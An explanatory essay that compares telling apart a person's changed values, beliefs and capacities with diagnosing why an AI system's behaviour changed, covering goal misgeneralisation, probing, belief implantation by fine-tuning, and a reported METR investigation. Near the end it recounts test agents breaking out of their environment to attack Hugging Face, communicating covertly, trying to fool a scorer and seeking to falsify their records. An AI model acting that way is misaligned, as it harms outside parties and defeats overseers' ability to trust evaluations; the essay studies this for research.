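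Cancer patients made a different mistake by missing a rise in their own ratings. *Temporal Comparisons and the Perception of Posttraumatic Growth* (Ransom, 2005) followed 88 people with early breast or prostate cancer, who rated their own positive attributes before and after radiotherapy. Afterwards they also tried to reproduce their first ratings. The ratings had risen, but the patients remembered the first ones as higher than they were, so they saw no significant change.

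Scores on the growth inventory correlated at 0.27 with the change patients thought had happened and at 0.12 with the actual change in their ratings. Ransom concludes that reported growth may reflect perceived change. With 88 patients, the difference between the two correlations is too small to settle this. Patients also gave their recollections and their reports of growth on the same occasion, so a good mood that day could have raised both.

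In *Actual Change and Inaccurate Recall Contribute to Posttraumatic Growth Following Radiotherapy* (2008), Ransom, Kennon Sheldon and Paul Jacobsen later found that patients' reports of growth were partly accurate. Patients who reported more growth had moved towards "intrinsic" goals, such as close relationships, and away from "extrinsic" ones, such as money and image. Errors in remembering their own attributes also contributed to the growth they reported.

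This is the best evidence here that people who say their priorities have changed can be right. But psychologists classify goals as intrinsic by their content, as Rokeach did with terminal values, rather than by whether a person wants them for their own sake. A patient who used to work for a promotion and now wants time with her children may have loved her children for their own sake all along. Carstensen's theory predicts the same shift in anyone who thinks they have less time left. To find out whether the patient's values have changed, someone would have to ask her why she had wanted the promotion.

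## Tests that separate the four in a person

Surveys describe groups, but the woman's friends want to know about one person. They can change one feature of her situation at a time and watch what she does. Suppose they make her three offers:

- an escort to the restaurant and back, which she agrees would cut the risk to one in two thousand;
- the crime figures, which persuade her that the risk without an escort is 0.01 per evening;
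- a visit from her friends at her own house.

The score for going out is still the value of company, minus harm times risk, minus effort. With an escort, the danger subtracts 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 if she minds harm as much as she used to, and 1,200 × 0.0005 = 0.6 if she minds it twelve times as much. Neither would keep her from an evening worth 10. The crime figures make a difference only if she had believed the risk was 0.12, since otherwise they match what she already believes. A visit involves no danger or effort and doesn't require her to leave the house, so it is worth whatever company is worth to her.

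| What has changed | She is offered an escort | She accepts the true risk | Her friends come to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the risk | Goes (8.95) | Goes (8) | Welcomes them (10) |
| The weight she gives to harm | Goes (8.4) | Stays (−3) | Welcomes them (10) |
| Her capacity to leave the house | Stays (8.95, but panic stops her) | Stays (8, but panic stops her) | Welcomes them (10) |
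| The value of company itself | Stays (−1.05) | Stays (−2) | Is indifferent (0) |

Her friends need all three offers to tell the rows apart. Without the visit, for example, they couldn't distinguish panic from a lost value.

The table is an invented illustration that nobody has validated on patients, and real people don't have scores like these. It also assumes that exactly one of the four things has changed. A person's choices alone fit any account of what she wants, so the tests can only help her friends choose among explanations they already find plausible.

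Three offers with two possible answers each allow eight patterns, but the table lists only four. If she goes out with an escort but doesn't care whether anyone visits, she may want the restaurant more than the company. If she refuses the escort but goes alone once she has seen the figures, she may hate being a burden. If her answers fit none of the four patterns, her friends at least know they have overlooked something.

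### What breaks the pattern

A mixture of causes can produce one of the four patterns without any such warning. Suppose the woman now puts the risk at 0.04 and minds harm three times as much. The danger again takes off 0.04 × 300 = 12, so she stays in. Once she accepts the true risk, going out scores 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, and she goes. Her answers match the top row exactly, so her friends will conclude that only her beliefs changed.

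The visit can also fail to reveal a large loss of value. If company has fallen from 10 to 1, an evening out with an escort scores 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05, so she stays in but is still mildly pleased to have visitors, which is also the pattern for panic. Her friends could look for signs that she tries to go out, since a woman who panics may get as far as putting on her coat, while one who barely cares probably won't.

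She may say she accepts the true risk but still feel in danger, like the visitors on the glass walkway. She will then stay home even after seeing the figures, as if she had given harm more weight. If she doesn't feel safe with an escort either, she will seem unable to leave the house.

If she accepts the figures completely and still stays in, a danger she had always known about may have started to count for her, so staying in doesn't prove that she has reweighted anything. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, attribute such changes to experiences or psychological changes rather than new information, so the figures may not reverse them.

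A lost capacity can look like a change in priorities or in terminal values. Some people panic less with a companion, so she might go with an escort but not alone, which looks like a change in priorities. If numbness or a dread of questions spoils company at home as well, she may give the same answers as if she had stopped valuing company. Concluding that she has stopped valuing it is probably the worst mistake her friends could make, because it would give them a reason to stop trying. They can reduce the risk by varying the visit, for instance by sending one friend who has promised to talk only about gardening.

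If the change is still under way, tests done months apart can mislead. Suppose fear of the streets keeps her in from January, and her liking for company fades during the spring. Her friends visit in March, and she welcomes them. They don't offer the escort and the figures until June, when she turns down both. Together, her answers suggest panic, though she has never had it.

Her friends should therefore make the offers close together and repeat them later. But choosing can change what people want. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) joke in *Preference change through choice* that a choice between cake and death is one of the last cases in which the theory of stable preferences is safe. If she agrees to a visit out of politeness, she may come to look forward to the next one, in which case her friends have helped create the preference they were testing for.

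### Guilt and grief over something neglected

Suppose her answers match the bottom row, but she feels guilty about missing a friend's fortieth birthday and cries over old photographs. People don't usually feel guilty about neglecting things they don't care about, so she may still value her friends in some way that the tests missed.

Research on moral injury offers some support for this. Moral injury is lasting harm from doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or suffering something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. *Moral Injury* (Litz and Walker, 2025) traces the term to Jonathan Shay, who applied it in 1994 to Vietnam veterans whose leaders had betrayed them. Shay thought moral injury involved an "undoing of character", which suggests that a person may lose their values as a result.

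Litz et al. (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, start from nearly the opposite view, that guilt and shame are "signs of an intact conscience". They reason that an act can injure someone morally only if it causes inner conflict, which it can do only if it contradicts her moral beliefs. So a soldier who can't forgive himself for shooting a civilian must still believe such killings are wrong. *Moral Injury* (2026) likewise attributes guilt and shame to a clash between a person's values and her behaviour.

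The argument is plausible, but Litz et al. present its conclusion as an assumption behind their treatment, and that conclusion follows largely from how they define moral injury. The argument doesn't establish that everyone who feels guilty still holds the value in question. The soldier had to hold the belief for the conflict to begin, but the guilt might outlast it.

There is little evidence that could settle this. In *Moral injury*, Litz (2025) calls the science immature. Of 2,569 publications since 2009 with the term in their titles, he counts only 331 peer-reviewed empirical studies, most of which used small convenience samples questioned only once. He also warns that distress can affect what people report about their past. For example, a depressed woman might feel guilty about neglecting friends she had in fact treated well.

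Weak guilt is not good evidence of a weak value either. Litz and Walker describe a study by Levi-Belz and colleagues in which people exposed more often to morally injurious events reported more severe guilt over five years, particularly if they struggled to forgive themselves or felt cut off from others. So two people who care equally about what they did may differ in how guilty they feel, because one found it easier to forgive himself.

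Her friends could not tell from a diagnosis of moral injury which of the four changes had happened. In Litz and Walker's revised definition, moral injury can include new ideas about what people are capable of, the loss of valued relationships and a sense that life has no purpose. They also note that it overlaps with avoidance and loss of pleasure. The same patient could have changed in her beliefs, her capacities and perhaps her values.

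Shame makes the visit harder to interpret. According to Litz et al., people feel guilty when they regret what they did and ashamed when they blame a flaw in themselves. Guilt at first tends to make them want to put things right. Shame involves expecting condemnation from people they value, so they hide from those people. A veteran may therefore refuse to see his brother because his brother's opinion matters so much to him. This is one reason to distinguish refusal from indifference, since a man who no longer cared about his brother would have little reason to go out of his way to avoid him.

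### Whether habit could produce the same guilt

The source of a person's guilt affects how much it reveals about their values. *John Rawls and Liberal Guilt* contrasts the Freudian view, that guilt is fear of an internalised authority such as a strict parent, with Rawls's view, that it grows out of love and expresses fellow feeling. If the woman's guilt is the kind Rawls describes, it is good evidence that she cares about her friends now, but if it is the kind Freud describes, she may feel it only because her mother taught her never to miss a birthday.

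In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher Peter Strawson links guilt and valuing more closely. He holds that making a moral demand on people consists in being prone to attitudes such as indignation when they disregard it, and he connects these attitudes with how offenders regard themselves. A natural extension of this view is that being prone to guilt is part of holding a moral demand, not just a sign of it. But Strawson also calls such attitudes "a prime realm of self-deception", so even on his view a particular pang of guilt could mislead.

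People who have left a religion provide a partial test of how much can outlast a commitment. Psychologists call the features of religion that persist afterwards "religious residue". In *To Hell With the Devil*, Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied 925 people to see whether this residue includes even negative beliefs, which one might expect people to drop quickly.

Behaviour can persist too. The British Psychological Society describes research in which people who lost their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. The researchers take this as evidence of residue, but someone may also keep volunteering because she sees herself as the sort of person who volunteers, or because she cares about the people she helps. By contrast, *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), which draws on eight samples totalling 11,017 people,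 reports a change in political attitudes.

This makes guilt from habit a real possibility, though none of it measures guilt directly. A man who gave up his faith ten years ago may still feel uneasy when he stays in bed on a Sunday, even if he no longer values worship.

One way to tell the difference is to see what relieves the guilt. If the woman cares about her friend, it should help to learn that the birthday went well, or to do something kind for the friend. If she is only reacting to a broken rule, good news about the friend should matter less, and a formal apology may be enough. The test isn't decisive, because someone who cares may still be unable to forgive herself.

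Even sincere guilt may concern a different value. The woman may feel guilty because she doesn't want to hurt her friends, although she no longer enjoys or wants their company. Missing them would be better evidence that she still wants their company, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since a person can miss her twenties without wanting to live in a shared flat again.

### Asking why it matters

Her friends could also ask what she wanted from company. If they ask why she went to choir, she might say she went to see them. If they then ask why seeing them mattered, she might say it cheered her up. If she can give no further reason for wanting to be cheerful, cheerfulness may have been the end and company only a means to it. If she had said instead that she just liked being with them, company itself would more likely have been the end.

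After each reason she gives, it helps to ask about a case where that reason is absent. Would she have gone if a pill had cheered her up just as much? If not, her answer about cheerfulness is more credible. If she would still have gone, company also mattered to her for some other reason, or for its own sake. Her friends can then ask the same questions about the present. If her answers still end with company, but she no longer believes the streets are safe, she still values company as an end.

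Someone may stop giving reasons because she is tired of the conversation, or because she has never put the remaining ones into words. Persistent questioning can also produce reasons that never motivated the person. A father who is repeatedly asked why he wants his daughter to be well may eventually say that he would be miserable if she weren't. His misery would result from caring about her, and it needn't be what he cares about. If he would refuse a drug that kept him happy while she suffered, his answer was wrong. An interviewer who accepted it would conclude that he had only ever wanted his own happiness, and would miss the change if he later stopped caring about her for her own sake.

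### Wishing to have the old value back

The woman might say, "I don't care about seeing them, but I wish I did." This suggests more strongly than plain indifference would that some of the old value has survived, particularly if she would accept treatment to recover the feeling. But she might want the feeling back for the sake of something else. Someone who has lost his faith may long to believe again because belief comforted him when his father died. He values the comfort, and his wish doesn't show that he still values serving God.

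The absence of a wish can also mislead. Litz et al. describe veterans who are convinced that they cannot be forgiven and deserve only to suffer. Such a man may say he has no wish to feel close to his children again because he thinks it would be wrong for him to enjoy their love. His low opinion of himself would then make it hard to see that he still values being close to them.

### Persistence and breadth

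A change that lasts for years is less likely to be a mood, but it could be a change in either values or beliefs, because beliefs can last just as long. Litz et al. suggest that each painful memory and each act of avoidance can strengthen a belief about oneself until it resists contrary evidence. A veteran who decides that he is a danger to his family may live alone for twenty years, and so never have the ordinary evenings at home that might prove him wrong.

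A short-lived change can still be a real change in values. A man may join a monastery, care about silence for its own sake for a year, and then stop caring about it. Losing the value doesn't mean he never had it. Persistence is stronger evidence of a change in values when circumstances have changed in ways that should have removed the other explanations. The woman's five years of staying at home are stronger evidence if her panic has gone and she has walked home safely many times.

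The breadth of a change is also evidence about its cause. A woman who has stopped valuing company should lose interest even in phoning her friends, but a fear of the streets would not affect those calls. A change across many situations therefore counts against a fear of the streets as the explanation.

A change that affects many parts of a person's life can still come from one belief. Litz et al. distinguish people who explain a wrong they did by the particular circumstances of war from people who explain it by a lasting flaw in themselves. A man who thinks he is tainted may avoid his wife, his church and his football team, because he believes the flaw goes with him everywhere. Exhaustion can have equally broad effects. A change in terminal values can also be narrow, as when a woman falls out of love with one person and feels the same as ever about everyone else.

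What the affected activities have in common matters more than how many there are. If the woman gives up everything that involves her friends but keeps solitary hobbies that are just as tiring and dangerous, neither exhaustion nor fear of the streets explains the pattern well. Shame still might, so her friends should also find out whether she thinks she deserves their company.

### Whether disowning a value shows that it is not one's own

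The woman may say that her caution isn't really her. She minds harm twelve times as much as she used to, and she hates minding it so much. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of such cases in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, such as to stay safe, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as to care less about safety. A second-order volition, in his terms, is a desire that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act.

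Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, and when he takes the drug anyway, he may feel moved by a force other than his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who can have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. On this account, the woman is like the unwilling addict if she wants to act on her love of company but acts on her caution instead.

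Her words are evidence of a conflict that her behaviour alone would not reveal, but they don't show that she lacks the value she disowns. The definition of a terminal value doesn't require a person to approve of it. She can dislike how much she minds harm and still mind it, just as a jealous man can be ashamed of his jealousy.

A standard objection to Frankfurt is that he hasn't explained why the second-order desire should represent the person. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a second-order desire that someone has implanted with a microchip or by hypnosis. Frankfurt could require a third-order desire in favour of it, but someone could have implanted that too, and so on without end. He replies that the desires that matter are the ones a person identifies with. The notes object that he then needs to explain what it means to identify with a desire, and that the desire being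 at a higher level isn't enough.

The same problem can arise without microchips. Suppose a controlling husband spends years persuading his wife that wanting to see her friends is childish. She still wants to see them, but she is ashamed of it and wishes she didn't. If her friends judged which desires were really hers by which ones she disowned, they would conclude that her desire to see them was foreign to her, even though it was her husband who instilled the shame.

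*It's Easy Being Free* points out that someone can also resolve such a conflict by revising her second-order volitions to fit her first-order desires, and that people change their ideas of themselves quite readily under this kind of pressure. The woman who now says that her caution isn't her might describe herself in five years as a careful person. She would have changed her mind about whether her caution is part of who she is, but she might care about avoiding harm exactly as much as before.

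Unlike Frankfurt, the philosopher Gary Watson thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether it fits what she values, not on her second-order desires. His view avoids the regress and explains why the controlled wife's desire for company could be her own. But her friends could apply it only if they already knew what she valued.

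## Telling an AI system's goals from its beliefs and abilities

Developers who want to know why an AI system has started to behave differently have much the same problem as the woman's friends. Suppose a program that books travel for a company begins to buy more expensive flights. It may give less weight to price than it used to, have wrong information about fares, or be unable to use the website that lists cheap flights. Its developers can rerun the same decision thousands of times and inspect the program's internal workings, which nobody can do with a friend. But they know far less about what goals a program could have than about what a person could want.

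A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes a utility function or a list of beliefs into it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a definition of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Goals can be defined in the same way. A stricter view also requires some internal structure that represents what the system believes. An ability is then whatever the system does reliably when its goals and beliefs give it reason to.

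If we know two of an agent's beliefs, goals and actions, we can usually make a fair guess at the third. Smith and colleagues doubt that this approach settles much about language models. We can safely assume that an animal has drives such as hunger and fear, then work out what it believes from what it does. But nobody is sure which drives to assume for a language model, or whether it has any. One candidate is reducing its error score in training, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal aims to spread its genes. Natural selection favoured animals that spread their genes, but the animals don't think about doing so.

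A language model's beliefs also change with the text it is given. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. But when a prompt gave it a role such as a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. They conclude that Gemini probably came to believe it was Qwen but was only playing the agent. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was just obeying an instruction in the Qwen case, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. That is reasonable evidence, though a model might also treat "you are" as a firmer instruction than "pretend".

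Even a single answer can be interpreted in several ways. In one test, a user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help him build a weapon, and asks for only a letter. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. It may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying, with no intention of deceiving him. Or it may have intended to deceive him but lacked the ability to leave out the explanation.

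### A capable agent with the wrong target

Researchers first separated a wrong goal from a missing ability in simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error to get more of a reward. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged and jumped well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

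In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in new conditions keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies has a capability failure instead.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction exact by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes. The agent may be heading for some goal, or it may be following a fixed policy with no goal. If it earns little reward but the goal explains its path better, they count this as goal misgeneralisation. They tried the method on simulated paths through a small maze. One simulated agent kept going to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability above 0.999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for another agent, which had memorised a single route and got lost when its starting point moved.

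The method works because the researchers assumed in advance that the only possible goals were the squares of the maze. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows why such an assumption is necessary. Langosco and colleagues say that in a more complex environment it is hard to draw up a useful list of possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

The researchers used a neater test to tell two particular goals apart. An agent whose goal is to move right and an agent whose goal is to reach the wall behave identically in an ordinary level, so they built a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. This also counts against the explanation that the agent's goal was to get the coin and it falsely believed the coin was beside the wall. An agent with that goal and belief should have stopped at the wall or turned back.

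The same experiment casts doubt on whether the agent has a single goal. Agents of this type have two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but the actor went straight through.

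Another game shows how a means can come to look like an end. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let it open more chests. Langosco and colleagues then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were now useless. The researchers describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible. It might instead have valued only chests and wrongly expected keys to be scarce. But it occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to collect the keys already in its inventory, which the screen displayed in a corner. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests would have had little reason to do that while it still had chests to open.

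The range of training conditions matters a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. The learning method matters too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline of 55.5%, and even that gain may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters. An agent with a different learning method learned to go for the coin, although it received no reward information in the new levels.

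These results also matter for repairing a faulty system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. Better predictions will help if the agent failed because it predicted badly, but they can make matters worse if the scoring is biased, because the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

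### The gap between belief and action

Moving a coin is easy, but language models act in settings where the possible goals are harder to list. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to measure a language model's beliefs and values separately and then check whether its actions fit them. They use words such as "belief" and "preference" for what they measure, but don't claim that the model has anything like human thoughts.

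The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, play 200 games on a 9×9 grid presented as text. In each game, the model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It made 3,194 decisions in total, each a move left, right, up or down. For each decision, the researchers recorded the move it chose after reasoning in writing and the move it chose when forced to answer immediately.

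They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes. A probe is a small program trained to read a fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Separate probes read where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each possible state of the game.

For its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, the approach whose limits Armstrong and Mindermann studied. They looked for a value g for each state that would make the model's actual moves as likely as possible, on the assumption that

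probability of a move ∝ e^(g of the state it leads to).

This is again the assumption that mistakes are random.

The researchers could then calculate the regret of each move, which is how much value the model lost by not making the best one. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.6 that the game is in state A and 0.4 that it is in state B, and that three moves have these invented values:

| Move | Value in state A | Value in state B | Expected value |
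|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Up | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the model goes up, it can expect 3. Given its beliefs, it should have gone left and expected 6. The difference of 3 is the belief-action gap, the part of the regret that comes from not acting on its own beliefs and values. If it had known the state, it could have gone left in A and right in B, and expected 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The further 3.2 is the value of perfect information, the part that comes from uncertainty. In general,

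regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information.

The belief-action gap is the closest thing in the study to the woman's panic at the door. The averages over all decisions were:

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

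After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, even though the beliefs had become less certain. The gap also shrank in the 762 decisions whose states the probes had not seen in training, from 0.316 to 0.199. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a clearer picture of its situation.

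The weakest part of the study is its estimate of the model's values. In states held back for testing, the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2% without reasoning, where guessing among four moves would give 25%. So when a move doesn't fit the estimated values, the estimate may be wrong, and the move may fit the model's actual values. The better fit after reasoning could also explain some of the fall in the gap, because fewer moves will tend to count as mistakes when the estimated values predict more of them.

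The activations don't seem to be the cause of the poor fit. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, the researchers fitted values to the best possible moves instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. So the activations contain enough information to rank the moves correctly, but the model's choices don't follow that ranking closely. The model may fail to use this information, or it may value something other than getting to the goal quickly.

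The rise in uncertainty is also questionable. The probes picked the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The model might have become less certain of its location, or its activations at the end of its reasoning might have had more to do with its next move. When the researchers questioned the model about its situation instead of probing its activations, its answers became slightly more certain around the point where it settled on a move, and were about 83% accurate both before and after.

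In three cases, the model correctly said that a wall blocked the way and still chose to move into it. The researchers asked about the wall in a separate run, so the model may not have used that information when it chose, even though these cases look like clear failures to act on a belief. Okcu and colleagues say their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

### Changing one thing at a time

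Experimenters can learn more by changing a model's beliefs or reasoning and checking whether its choices change accordingly. Okcu and colleagues took the written reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another in which the model had made a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had followed the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. Nudging the model's activations towards a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random nudge of the same size. Evidently, a probe can read information from activations even when changing that information there has little effect on what the model does.

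Inserting someone else's reasoning may change many things at once, so it doesn't show whether beliefs, values or something else made the difference. To change a belief, researchers can use synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write many documents that present a false claim as true, then train the model they are studying on these documents as if they were ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes training models on 40,000 such documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The subjects include false tips for baking cakes and false facts about Roman concrete.

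Suppose the travel program never books a certain cheap airline, and its developers suspect that it believes the airline often cancels flights. They could train a copy on documents that describe the airline as reliable. If the copy starts to book the airline, the belief was probably the reason the program avoided it. If the copy now says that the airline is reliable but still avoids it, they should look for a goal or a missing ability that would explain the avoidance. This test is like showing the woman the crime figures and has the same weakness, because a model may also repeat a claim without relying on it when it acts.

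According to Smith and colleagues, Slocum and colleagues found that the method doesn't always implant a belief, and that it fails more often when the claim is implausible. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that it works best when the documents agree with one another and state the claim clearly. It made little difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were well known, invented or missing. A person would usually want to know who was making a claim before believing it, so the model may not weigh evidence as a person does.

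Implanted beliefs can also weaken when someone argues against them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a less resource-intensive method, which trains a model to accept facts listed in its prompt. This worked better than putting the facts in the prompt of a model without that training, but when someone argued with the model over several turns, its belief was weaker than one implanted by full training on documents. If developers tested the travel program with a belief this fragile, they might find no change in its bookings and wrongly attribute that to its goals.

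Smith and colleagues suggest focusing on beliefs that affect more than a model's statements. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is of a particular gender but not to reveal this, and the belief still affects how the models treat the user. Even then, a model may be acting as if something were true without believing it. Training can also have effects unrelated to the belief, so the developers of the travel program should train another copy on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject, such as gardening. If that copy also starts to book the cheap airline, the new belief wasn't the reason.

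No equally clean method exists for changing a goal, because retraining tends to alter other conduct as well.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face believed and wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

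A false belief explains much of what the agents did. They had already worked out the correct answers by a method the rules forbade. They concluded from a research paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting their answers. Instead, they put great effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and some came to hope that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues.

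METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 of the attackers, each of which could have several. They classified 97 attackers as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 in shared computing resources or access, and 21 in helping other agents. METR judges that the attackers were mainly trying to understand the scorer rather than steal answers.

Most of these motives are instrumental, in the sense used for people. An agent presumably wanted to understand the scorer so that it could pass, but it may or may not have valued passing for its own sake. A wish to help other agents is more likely to be a terminal value, because some agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. But several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. Another agent abandoned an experiment that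 might have helped the others because it judged the risk to its own result too high. The agents may have cared about one another's success but cared more about their own. They may also have helped out of habit, since one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in certain cases.

The agents don't seem to have believed that the attack was allowed. METR found many passages in which they recognised that the attack was outside their task and none in which they decided that it was part of the task, though METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. One agent refused to take part and another limited what it did, but such scruples very rarely changed the agents' behaviour. Any weight they gave to staying within their instructions was usually too little to stop them.

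The agents didn't lack skill, but many had a task that nobody could have completed. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. METR thinks that impossible tasks led agents to look widely for ways to cheat. An agent with the same goals might have behaved well if its task had been possible, so good conduct on easier tests would not have shown that its goals were sound.

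Most of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider such reasoning a sound basis for labelling deception in current models, but warn that it doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its decisions. METR noticed that agents which wanted to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which is some reason to think they wrote it candidly. But the transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read them, and these tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable.

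The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so a mistake about one scorer can't be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

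METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. With access, investigators could rerun the test and tell the agents truthfully that no scorer would read the record of their work. If the agents then submitted the answers they already had and left other companies alone, they had probably attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. If they kept exploring and sharing what they found, they probably had a goal besides passing, such as the success of the other agents.

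## Whether pressure or retraining has changed an AI system's goals

Suppose the travel program spends a day answering emails from passengers who hate dawn departures, and by evening it is booking expensive midday flights. Its developers can rerun the same booking on the program as it was that morning.

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context changes during a conversation. It consists of the instructions, messages and replies that the model takes as input. The angry emails affect the program through its context, whereas retraining would change its weights.

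### Starting a fresh conversation

The first test is to open a new conversation with the original instructions and none of the emails, and see whether the program books cheap flights again. A model's output is partly random, so the developers should repeat the test many times. If the cheap flights return, something in the old conversation caused the change. If they don't, the developers should check for other causes, such as saved notes, edited instructions or a rise in fares, before concluding that the weights have changed.

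A program can pass this test without having a stable goal. A fresh conversation starts with the same weights and the same text, so the old behaviour should return whatever caused the change. One program might have the goal of saving the company money but have concluded from the emails that the company now cares more about comfort. Another might have no lasting goal and follow whatever the latest text suggests. A third might have lost track of its task. All three would book cheap flights again in a fresh conversation.

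The same emails would probably change the program's bookings a second time, because its tendency to respond to them is in its weights. An agent that works for weeks in one long conversation may also never get a fresh start. Models may act differently when a conversation looks like a test, so a fresh conversation that looks like one can give a misleading result.

### Trauma narratives and anxiety scores

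*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) is the study that sounds closest to the woman's case. It tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with a standard anxiety questionnaire, which has 20 items, such as "I am tense", and total scores from 20 to 80. With no story, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which would count as little or no anxiety in a person. After first-person accounts of trauma, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it averaged 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the reported average was 44.4, though the 25 scores in the published table average 45.3. Neutral text raised the score less than any of the trauma stories did.

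"Trauma" is only an analogy here. The model processed about 300 words describing something that had happened to somebody else. The story left no lasting trace, because the researchers sent the 20 items separately, with the story before each one, so every answer in effect came from a fresh conversation. Ben-Zion and colleagues also call the model's "state anxiety" a metaphor.

They measured what the model reported about itself, not its goals, priorities or task performance. A model that has just processed a frightened person's account may simply continue in that person's voice. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a similar study in which Wekenborg and colleagues induced sadness and anxiety in several models with written scenarios and lowered the ratings with a mindfulness exercise. According to the paper, they acknowledge that their models might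 be following an expected narrative.

*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), an earlier study, comes closer to measuring behaviour. Researchers had models write about something that made them anxious, then placed that text before the questions. Scores rose predictably and, according to the title, anxiety can also induce bias. More biased answers are a change in conduct, but a different voice or worse reasoning could produce them as easily as a different goal. To learn about priorities, researchers would have to give a model the ambush story and then a choice, for example between a cheap flight and a safer one.

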